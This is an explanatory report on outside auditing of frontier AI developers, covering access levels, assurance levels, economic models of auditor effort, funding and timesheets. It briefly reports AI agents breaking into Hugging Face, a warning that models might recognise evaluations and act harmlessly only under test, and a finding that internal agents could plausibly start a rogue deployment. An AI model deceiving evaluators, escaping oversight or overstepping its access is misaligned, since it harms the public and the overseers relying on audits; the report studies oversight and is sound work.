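# Third-party auditing of frontier AI systems and how auditors' effort can be verified

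## What a frontier AI audit is and what counts as effort

A frontier AI audit is a check on an AI developer by an outside organisation. The auditor uses information the developer does not publish to examine its safety and security claims and the systems and working practices behind them. "Frontier AI" refers to general-purpose systems close to the best that exist; one working definition includes systems up to a year behind the leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop such systems. The readers of an audit include regulators, insurers, investors, businesses that build products on the model, and the public, and hardly any of them could repeat the tests.

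Few outside checks have been that thorough. Most have tested a single model in the days or weeks before its release, and the people who run them usually call them "evaluations" or "assessments" rather than audits. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires a developer to bring in an outside evaluator, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. In September 2026, however, six companies signed a document at the White House promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

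Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the auditing field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio do much of the best-known work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists METR as testing for automated AI research, sabotage and "rogue replication" (a model copying itself beyond its developer's control), SecureBio for biological risks, and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour. Among commercial firms, Pattern Labs simulates attacks on computer networks. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Governments run tests through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University researchers sometimes take part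 as well.

### From a claim to a published conclusion

A developer about to release a model might claim that it cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses this kind of claim as an example in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and describes how its members usually arrive at one. They first test whether the model has reached a capability level they decided in advance to treat as dangerous. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. An auditor could check either stage.

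Before any testing, the auditor and the developer agree on which versions of the model and which documents the auditor will see, how long it will have access, and what it may publish. The auditor in this example would ask for a version without the usual safeguards, because it can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if the model refuses every question about them.

The auditor then tests the model. It can check the developer's own work, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. To do this, it re-runs some of the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually those with surprising results or results just short of a threshold, and considers whether they measure the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may measure only knowledge of microbiology. Re-running tests takes some judgement, because models do not give the same answer every time and a small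 change of wording can shift the score. The auditor can also use its own methods, including red-teaming, which means trying to get round the safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour. The Forum describes this kind of work as open-ended. The auditor chooses what to try and, within the agreed time, when to stop.

The auditor still has to interpret the scores. If the model answers most questions about laboratory procedure but fails at longer tasks, the auditor has to decide whether the model can't do them or would have succeeded with better prompts, extra tools or more attempts. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called "elicitation", and it takes time. The auditor also has to judge whether results on test questions support a claim about real people in real laboratories.

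Developers commonly review the written results of an audit before publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The public may eventually see the auditor's own report or a few lines in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model.

In 2026, SecureBio assessed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Citing SecureBio's disclosure, NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, but that SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio volunteered this information. Without it, someone reading the conclusion could not have known how much testing supported it. SecureBio bases its practices on AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions from an industry group called the AI Evaluator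 Forum.

### Effort, access, skill and findings

An auditor's effort consists of the skilled staff time and computing power it spent, the access it used, and the range of tests it ran. The most common proxy is the number of days the auditor had with the model. This is a poor measure because one person or ten could be working during that time, and an auditor who gets access seven days before a launch may not spend all seven testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the UK AI Security Institute as having three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and METR as working for three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5. miclchen gathered the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so individual entries should be treated with some caution.

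Even a count of days can mislead. For METR's work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree if the 15 were working days. AEF-1 suggests that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for a substantially new system, but that period could cover very different amounts of work.

Access is what the developer lets the auditor see and use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word it produces or some of its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any procedure on the model without copying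 it. White-box access is full access, including to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). These degrees don't cover internal documents, training data or conversations with staff, and an auditor can have plenty of those with only black-box access to the model.

Black-box access is enough for red-teaming and for testing the model on unfamiliar kinds of input. An auditor with white-box access to the model's internals can also trace which features drive a behaviour. It can add a "steering vector", an adjustment to the activations that might make the model more cautious, for example, and measure how the answers change. This matters most where the model may notice that it is under test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise an evaluation could look harmless during testing and behave differently once in use. It wants evaluators to have white-box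 access so that they can use steering to counter this. If Apollo is right, even a year of black-box testing might fail to expose such a model, because extra hours do not make up for missing access.

Most auditors have had little more than black-box access. In November 2026, OpenAI offered more access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this included some source code and training data. An outside researcher quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the scope of that access very narrow.

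How much an auditor can learn in an hour depends on skill. A biologist who has handled pathogens will ask questions that a general tester would not think of, and an engineer who is good at building tools around a model may get it to complete a task that had seemed beyond it. Findings are a poor measure of effort, because an auditor can stumble on a serious flaw within an hour or search well for months when there is nothing to find.

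### What "nothing found" is worth

When an auditor reports a flaw, others can check it without knowing how long the auditor searched. If the auditor shares a prompt that gets weapon instructions out of the model, someone else can try it, though the model may need several tries to repeat the answer and the developer may dispute how serious the problem is. A clean result, meaning a report that the tests found no serious problem, can't be checked this way. Its value depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one.

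Suppose two equally skilled auditors with the same access look for the same flaw in a model, and both report "nothing found". One spent a day and made 100 attempts, while the other spent three months and made 5,000. If the model has the flaw and it shows up once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the one-day auditor would miss it with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%, and the three-month auditor with probability 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

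A reader can use this to estimate how likely the model is to have the flaw. If the reader's initial estimate that the flaw exists is *p*, and the chance that the auditor would miss it is *m*, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a flaw after a clean result is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). Someone who began at 30% should still be at about 28% after the one-day report but at about 0.3% after the three-month report, even though the two reports could be identical word for word.

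These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of a longer search. They are based on the assumption that every attempt is independent, but 5,000 variations on one prompt may amount to only a few distinct tries. More attempts also don't help if the flaw appears only in a setting that the auditor never tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the tests. So the reader needs to know what the auditor did during the three months as well as how long the search lasted.

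### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much they can rely on an audit. Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that aims to make frontier auditing happen, not mainly to do the audits itself.

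| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the developer hides |
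| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, extensive documents, interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the developer's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The developer has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
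| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels describe confidence about the company as well as the model, because a developer runs many systems at once. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier internal version is outside the audit's scope. An AAL-1 audit does little to rule this out, and its conclusions go out of date quickly.

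Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, but think that with serious investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted report and agreed with its assessment.

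The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on the developer's word. An AAL-1 auditor accepts the developer's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered directly, but assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that the developer is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the developer has ample resources and takes every chance to cheat.

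The scale defines effort much less exactly. Brundage and his co-authors say that higher levels need more time and talent, and they ask for "limited" red-teaming at AAL-1 and "extensive" red-teaming at AAL-2. They set no minimum staff hours, computing power or number of attempts for any level, and they do not say how many of the developer's tests an AAL-2 auditor has to reproduce. They come closest to quantifying the work in their cost estimates, which are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They describe all of these estimates as very uncertain. At an assumed $200 an hour, the AAL-1 figure would pay for 1,500 to 3,000 hours if the whole sum went on staff. But two people working full time for three weeks, or about 240 hours in total, could also fit the description of AAL-1.

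The looseness is understandable, since the scale is mainly meant for dealing with developers who make mistakes or deceive. Brundage and his co-authors largely assume that auditors are diligent, and their assumptions for AAL-3 include at least one honest and competent auditor. Some of their proposals would test that diligence. They propose that auditors document their procedures in enough detail for others to repeat them, that an oversight body could inspect the audit itself at AAL-3, and that several teams with no shared dependencies would verify the results independently at AAL-4. Only the documentation applies to the two levels they consider within reach, and it helps a reader only if someone other than the auditor can see it.

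## Why auditors may do less than an audit needs

The AI Assurance Levels largely assume that auditors are diligent, but even honest auditors can have reasons to search less than they should. Whoever pays for an audit usually can't see how many hours went into the report. If the auditor found nothing, the payer can't judge the work by its findings either. Economists call it "moral hazard" when one party decides how careful to be and the people who suffer most of the harm from carelessness can't see how careful it is.

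### A simple model of hidden effort

Suppose an AI system has a serious flaw with probability 0.2, and an auditor who works for *e* hours would find that flaw, if it exists, with probability

*q*(*e*) = 1 − exp(−*e*/500)

The first 500 hours give a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and the next 500 raise this only to 86%. Each hour costs the auditor $200. The developer pays a fixed fee, which the auditor keeps however long it works. If the auditor misses the flaw, there is some probability *t* that people later trace the damage back to the audit, and the auditor then loses $5 million in compensation, reputation and business. Its expected costs are

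200*e* + 0.2 × exp(−*e*/500) × *t* × 5,000,000

where 200*e* is the cost of the work and the rest is the expected penalty. An auditor who wants to keep the total as low as possible will stop once another hour would cost more than it takes off the penalty. This happens at *e* = 500 × ln(10*t*), or at zero hours if *t* is 10% or lower.

| What a missed flaw costs the auditor | Best number of hours for the auditor | Chance of missing an existing flaw |
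|---|---|---|
| $5 million, with a 10% chance of tracing | 0 | 100% |
| $5 million, with a 30% chance of tracing | 549 | 33% |
| $100 million, every time | about 2,650 | 0.5% |

At a 10% chance of tracing, even the first hour of work costs $200 and reduces the expected penalty by only $200. The last row shows how many hours the auditor would work if the flaw caused $100 million of public harm and the auditor bore all of it. Going from 549 hours to 2,650 would reduce the expected public harm by about $6.6 million, but the auditor would pay the full cost of about $420,000 and get very little of the benefit.

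These numbers are illustrative, and real auditors care about more than money. The model also leaves out a problem that would further reduce auditors' effort: a developer may not rehire an auditor who reports a flaw. If reporting the flaw would cost the auditor $500,000 in future contracts, its best choice at a 30% chance of tracing falls from 549 hours to about 347. If the lost contracts are worth $1 million, its best choice is not to search at all.

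That auditor would still report a flaw it happened to find, provided that hiding one carries the same 30% risk of exposure, because it would expect to lose $1.5 million by hiding the flaw and only $1 million by reporting it. But it has no reason to look for flaws, so readers would learn nothing from its clean results, even though they would be truthful.

### Paying for what can be counted

If a payer rewards an auditor for work that is easy to measure, such as the number of tests run, the auditor may neglect other work. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this can happen, using a model of a worker who divides effort between tasks that the employer can measure and tasks that it can't. A teacher, for example, prepares pupils for standardised tests and also teaches them to think for themselves, but only the test scores are easy to count. If the school pays for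 scores, the teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on everything else.

With one task of each kind, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *kB*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and *k* is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour they add to the measured one. If *k* is 1 and the two tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is zero and the employer should pay a fixed wage. This assumes the worker would do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, because they enjoy it or think it matters. Otherwise, the bonus couldn't take any hours away from it.

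Prompts, benchmark questions and days on site are easy to count in an AI audit, but it is much harder to measure whether an auditor thought of a new way for the system to fail, noticed something odd in a transcript, or spent a week on better elicitation that led nowhere. An auditor paid per attempt has a good reason to send thousands of variations on one prompt. Hourly pay distorts the work less because it also covers the tasks that are hard to measure, but an auditor can still fill the hours with routine test runs.

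The amount of material an auditor processes can be a poor measure of how much judgement it applies, as an inquiry in August 2026 showed. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers disclosed all this, and nothing suggests that they were shirking. But if they had been paid for each transcript processed, they would have had an incentive to delegate even more.

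Legal requirements can have a similar effect. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, discussed this in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. A law has to specify something officials can check, and it is much easier to check that an audit took place than that it was any good.

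### When the developer is the customer

AI auditors get most of their money from donors and the developers they assess, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may end up "rubber stamping", and that bias towards the client need not be conscious. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors direct payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rule protects the fee for the current audit, but the developer can still give the next contract to someone else.

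Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). These are planned investments, not audit fees, so they give little idea of how many hours of testing will result.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the companies were forming a joint business group around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. The day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture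 for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not seem to meet this condition, and an unfavourable report could put much of its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation work. However, the evaluation deal is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in more evaluators.

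*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the energy company Enron to show how side business can compromise an auditor. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. The paper adds that evaluators who used to work for an AI developer may still own shares in it, and that others may hope to work there later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

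An auditor who refuses the developer's money still needs its permission to access its systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they hope developers will "let us back in". She asked what they were avoiding saying to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name an evaluator or describe a finding that anyone had left out. But Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, also say that because auditors need access to future models, they may avoid findings or disclosures that would upset the developer.

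The non-profit Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. The pilot lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they had not settled the details when Transluce announced the pilot. Transluce will therefore be writing about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger project. It has promised, however, to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

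Auditors also depend on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are likely to be. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, 2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, auditors will learn less from each hour they spend at OpenAI, whatever their incentives.

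### Auditor shopping and light audits

If several auditors are available, a developer can choose the one it expects to be most lenient. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this to credit ratings in an interview with Jefferson Public Radio. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted.

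Shopping can mislead readers even if every auditor does its best. Suppose three auditors each have a one-in-three chance of missing a flaw, as they would after 549 hours in the example above, and that these chances are independent. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report misses the flaw is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Banning pay that depends on an auditor's findings would not prevent this.

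Credit ratings use similar scales, so investors can notice when one agency is consistently more generous than another. AI auditors often test for different things, which makes it hard to tell a lenient auditor from one with a narrow assignment. A developer may not need to change auditors, because it can negotiate a smaller audit with the one it has. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Two months later, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, and Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms.

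Developers have reasons to want a quick audit. A long one can delay a release while competitors launch their own models, and it takes staff away from building the next model. If readers treat all clean results alike, a developer also gains little from a more careful search. An auditor who insisted on 2,650 hours would have to charge about $420,000 more than one who stopped at 549, for a report that might look the same. Some assessments are very short. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, for example, although nobody has shown that OpenAI cut the time to get a better result.

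California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The allegation is untested and does not concern OpenAI's dealings with auditors. Bauer-Kahan raised a more relevant concern, telling Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models for show, to reassure the public, without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this, but O'Shaughnessy's warning about minimum compliance suggests that requiring an audit would not be enough.

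### Why some auditors search hard anyway

Many auditors care about more than money, which the simple model leaves out. People often join a safety non-profit because they worry about what AI might do, so they will do some careful work that nobody measures. A specialist auditor also has little to sell besides its reputation, so damage to that reputation would cost it more than $5 million. If a missed flaw could cost the auditor $71 million, and the chance of the flaw being traced to it were 10%, its best choice would rise from zero hours of work to about 1,330.

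That figure comes from METR, which CNBC says announced in August 2026 that it had commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments are promised money and may cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. It took no payment from OpenAI for its part in the Hugging Face inquiry and, The Straits Times reported, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

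METR has published unwelcome conclusions and kept its access. For its *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. OpenAI worked with METR afterwards, in August and November. This is evidence that developers do not always punish criticism. It is weaker evidence about how they treat smaller auditors, because METR is well known, has few substitutes, and did not single out one company in its conclusion.

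Developers sometimes want auditors to find faults as well. A flaw an auditor finds before release is usually cheaper to fix than one customers or attackers find later, and the Hugging Face attack showed how embarrassing a late discovery can be. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the models' worst-case risks. OpenAI says it changed its method because of their advice and recorded which recommendations it adopted.

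A developer may want to know about a fault without wanting the public to know. It may therefore reward an auditor for thorough private advice but still prefer a reassuring public report. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such an arrangement could get a lot of effort from the auditor and still give outsiders little to rely on.

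### Who else could choose and pay auditors

A donor-funded auditor doesn't depend on a fee from the developer, so it has less to lose by reporting a flaw. But donations don't help with access, and a donor may be no better than a developer at judging how hard an auditor searched. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising makes it less certain that philanthropy is insufficient for the best-known organisation, but most auditors are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes, including roughly 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

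Outside money can also come from taxpayers or investors. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Publicly funded auditors can face political pressure, and investors will eventually want the companies they fund to have customers, some of whom may be the developers under test.

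Another option is for developers to pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at about $10 million to $50 million per company. Each contribution would pay for 10 to 50 AAL-2 audits at roughly $1 million per audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the auditors and rotate them so that none came to depend on a single developer. Siegel-Singh favours pooling too, and Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

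A pooled fund would make an auditor less afraid of losing its next contract. In the example with $1 million at stake, removing that fear would raise the auditor's best choice from zero hours to 549. That is still about a fifth of the 2,650 hours that would be best for the public, because the work is no easier to check when a fund pays for it than when the developer does. Competitors who set up a joint fund may run into antitrust law, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent body to run it. Their proposal relies on companies agreeing to contribute, though a company would save money by staying out.

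A third party could assign auditors even if developers continued to pay. This would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned, paid centrally and subject to back-checks. Assignment would be harder in AI because auditors are so specialised. A random draw could send a team of biologists to test whether a model can break into computer networks. The assigning body would need to know which teams were qualified for each job, and there may be only one or two. Regular rotation also has a drawback, since each new team has to learn the developer's systems before it can search them well.

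Government licensing is a weaker version of this. Fathom proposes that governments license "independent verification organizations" to check AI developers, and CNBC reports that California passed two laws on them in 2026, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fathom's Andrew Freedman argues that without government oversight, auditors who depend on big developers for revenue would start rubber-stamping. A licence that auditors can lose gives them a reason to be careful, but a developer could still shop among the licensed firms unless the rules also cover how auditors are chosen and paid.

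Brundage and colleagues point out that insurers might be better customers for audits than developers, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But insurers would care mainly about losses they have to cover, which may not include the worst public harms. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could offer lower premiums to developers who undergo credible audits, though they say this will be difficult because AI risks may be global and affect many policyholders at once. They also want the law to make developers responsible for harm, to give them more reason to pay for a rigorous search.

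Legislators could make auditors liable as well. In the model, a larger penalty leads the auditor to work more hours, but the penalty would have to be enormous. To make the auditor choose 2,650 hours, it would need to be about $333 million at a 30% chance of tracing, or $1 billion at 10%. Even the smaller figure is more than four times METR's $71 million. A small auditor would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so raising the penalty beyond what it could pay would add little incentive. Some auditors would probably leave the field, and others would hedge their reports until they contained almost no information. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, while trying to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable.

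A court would also need to distinguish a careless auditor from an unlucky one. Even after 2,650 hours, an auditor in the example would miss one in every 200 existing flaws. The auditor would need a record of its work to defend itself.

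## Recording staff hours and compute

An audit record should show at least how many hours staff worked and how much computing power the tests used. Compute is easier to check because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can count every request, while often only the auditor counts staff hours.

### What a timesheet needs to contain

A reader can learn little from a total such as "240 hours". The staff might have spent 150 of those hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, or 150 setting up software and another 60 writing the report. A useful timesheet gives the person, their relevant skill, the task and the date. It also separates time spent working with the model from time spent preparing, reading results or writing. These invented entries are for an audit of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon:

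| Date | Person and skill | Task | With the model | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | A, virologist with laboratory experience | Asked a version without safeguards to fix a failed procedure | 4 hours | 2 hours writing questions |
| 7 September | B, software engineer | Built a tool that lets the model search scientific papers | 1 hour | 6 hours coding |
| 8 September | A, virologist with laboratory experience | Read the transcripts of overnight tests | 0 hours | 7 hours reading |

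A virologist's hours can't replace an engineer's, so a single total doesn't show which expertise the audit was short of. The auditor could publish hours by role instead of by name, and keep the names for anyone who later reviews the work.

The dates of testing matter because developers often change a model while auditors are testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The first version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one did so in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Hours spent testing the first version would be weaker evidence about the newer one.

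Time with the model is not necessarily the most valuable. The engineer's six hours of coding may do more to bring out the model's abilities than the virologist's four hours of questioning it. But a short access period limits only the time with the model. An auditor with four days of access can prepare for weeks beforehand and read transcripts for weeks afterwards, and a single total of hours would make the four days look like a much longer test.

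Work by AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out a task step by step, needs its own entry. Agents can run tests overnight when no staff are working. Auditors also use them to read results, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack did. If a timesheet counted ten hours of reading by an agent as ten staff hours, readers would think people had examined the transcripts far more closely than they had.

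### What can back up a timesheet

The access period limits how many hours testers can spend using the model. If three testers each have an account for ten working days of eight hours, they can use the model for a total of 240 hours. A claim of 320 hours would imply overtime, extra accounts or a mistake. The developer's account records can narrow the estimate because they show when each tester logged in and sent requests. If one account had no activity for four of the ten days, a reviewer can ask what that tester was doing on those days.

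Working papers, such as draft questions, changes to the test software, comments on transcripts and meeting notes, can support an auditor's claim about hours spent away from the model. They are more convincing if a system outside the auditor's control recorded their dates, because an auditor could otherwise write a week's notes in an afternoon and backdate them. Payroll records and invoices can confirm that the auditor paid for someone's time, though not what that person did with it. An embedded evaluator also leaves traces at the developer's offices, such as door records and activity on a company laptop.

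Records of staff hours and compute can't show how much someone thought, read or paid attention. A tester can leave a session open during lunch, or have their best idea on the way home, when no system is recording. Someone who opened 200 transcripts may have read them all or scrolled to the end of each. An auditor could install software that tracks keystrokes or eye movements, but staff would probably hate it, and it would reward them for looking busy. A reviewer would learn more by asking a tester why they gave up on an approach, or what seemed odd in a transcript. Good answers are evidence that the tester paid attention to those parts of the work, but they don't show whether the job took 20 hours or 40.

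The outside records therefore cover only a small part of the timesheet. In the example above, the two people worked 20 hours and spent only five of them using the model. The other 15 would not appear in the developer's account records.

### Audit hours in finance

Accountants have recorded their hours for decades, partly to bill clients, and regulators have made some of these figures public. For each audit of a public company in the United States, the accounting firm files Form AP with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. The form names the partner in charge and any other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the total audit hours, along with that firm's share or a range for it. Firms can estimate the shares if they don't have the actual hours.

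An investor can use Form AP to find out that a firm in another country did 30% of an audit, but not whether that was 30% of 1,000 hours or of 10,000, because the form doesn't require the total. A similar disclosure could still be useful for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where one auditor lacks the necessary expertise, and readers of an audit report would want to know how much of the work the best-known organisation did itself.

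In November 2024 the PCAOB went further and adopted a rule that would have required larger firms to publish figures such as partners' and managers' share of hours, their workloads and the experience of staff. Accounting firms objected to the cost and argued that readers would misunderstand the numbers without context. The PCAOB withdrew the rule in February 2025, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had decided whether to approve it, as was required for it to take effect. AI auditors could raise the same objections, and the cost would be a bigger problem for them because most are small.

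South Korean audit reports disclose much more. They include an attachment that lists the number of people and hours by rank, including specialists, and the main audit activities with their dates. This is close to what a reader of an AI audit would need, although it doesn't show how well anyone worked. Under a law that took effect in November 2018, the national institute of accountants also sets standard audit hours based on a company's size and other characteristics. If an audit falls far short of the standard, the regulator can assign the company an auditor.

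Standard hours would be hard to set for AI audits. The Korean institute can compare thousands of audits of fairly similar accounts each year, while AI auditors have completed only a few audits, which covered different risks in models that change every few months. Requiring a set number of hours would also give auditors a reason to report hours they didn't work.

Timesheets can also understate the hours worked. In a study published in 1996, David Otley and Bernard Pierce surveyed senior audit staff at large accounting firms in Ireland and found that they often worked hours they didn't report, especially when a job's time budget was hard to meet. Staff who go over budget risk looking slow, so some finish the work in the evening and leave it off the timesheet. The next budget is then based on the reported hours, which were too few to do the work. Otley and Pierce also linked tight budgets to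 worse work, such as superficial reviews of documents.

AI auditors face similar pressure when a developer fixes the access period and a funder fixes the fee. People who hide overtime may also be working less carefully, so under-reported hours could matter to the reader even though they would make a clean result look less well supported than it is. A reviewer should probably be suspicious if every timesheet in a project matches its budget exactly.

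### Four ways to count compute

Auditors can measure compute in tokens, attempts, dollars or hours of running time. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and developers normally measure and charge for model use by the token.

Token counts depend on what the auditor includes. An agent that works in steps usually sends the model the whole history of the task at each step. If it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the task generates 100,000 tokens of new text. But the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 5.05 million. An auditor could report either number as "tokens used".

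*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts all input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test, but not those of a second model that grades some of the answers. The paper gives the usual limit for one set of exam questions as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. The difference hardly matters for a single question with a long answer, but for an agent the two counts could differ by a factor of 50.

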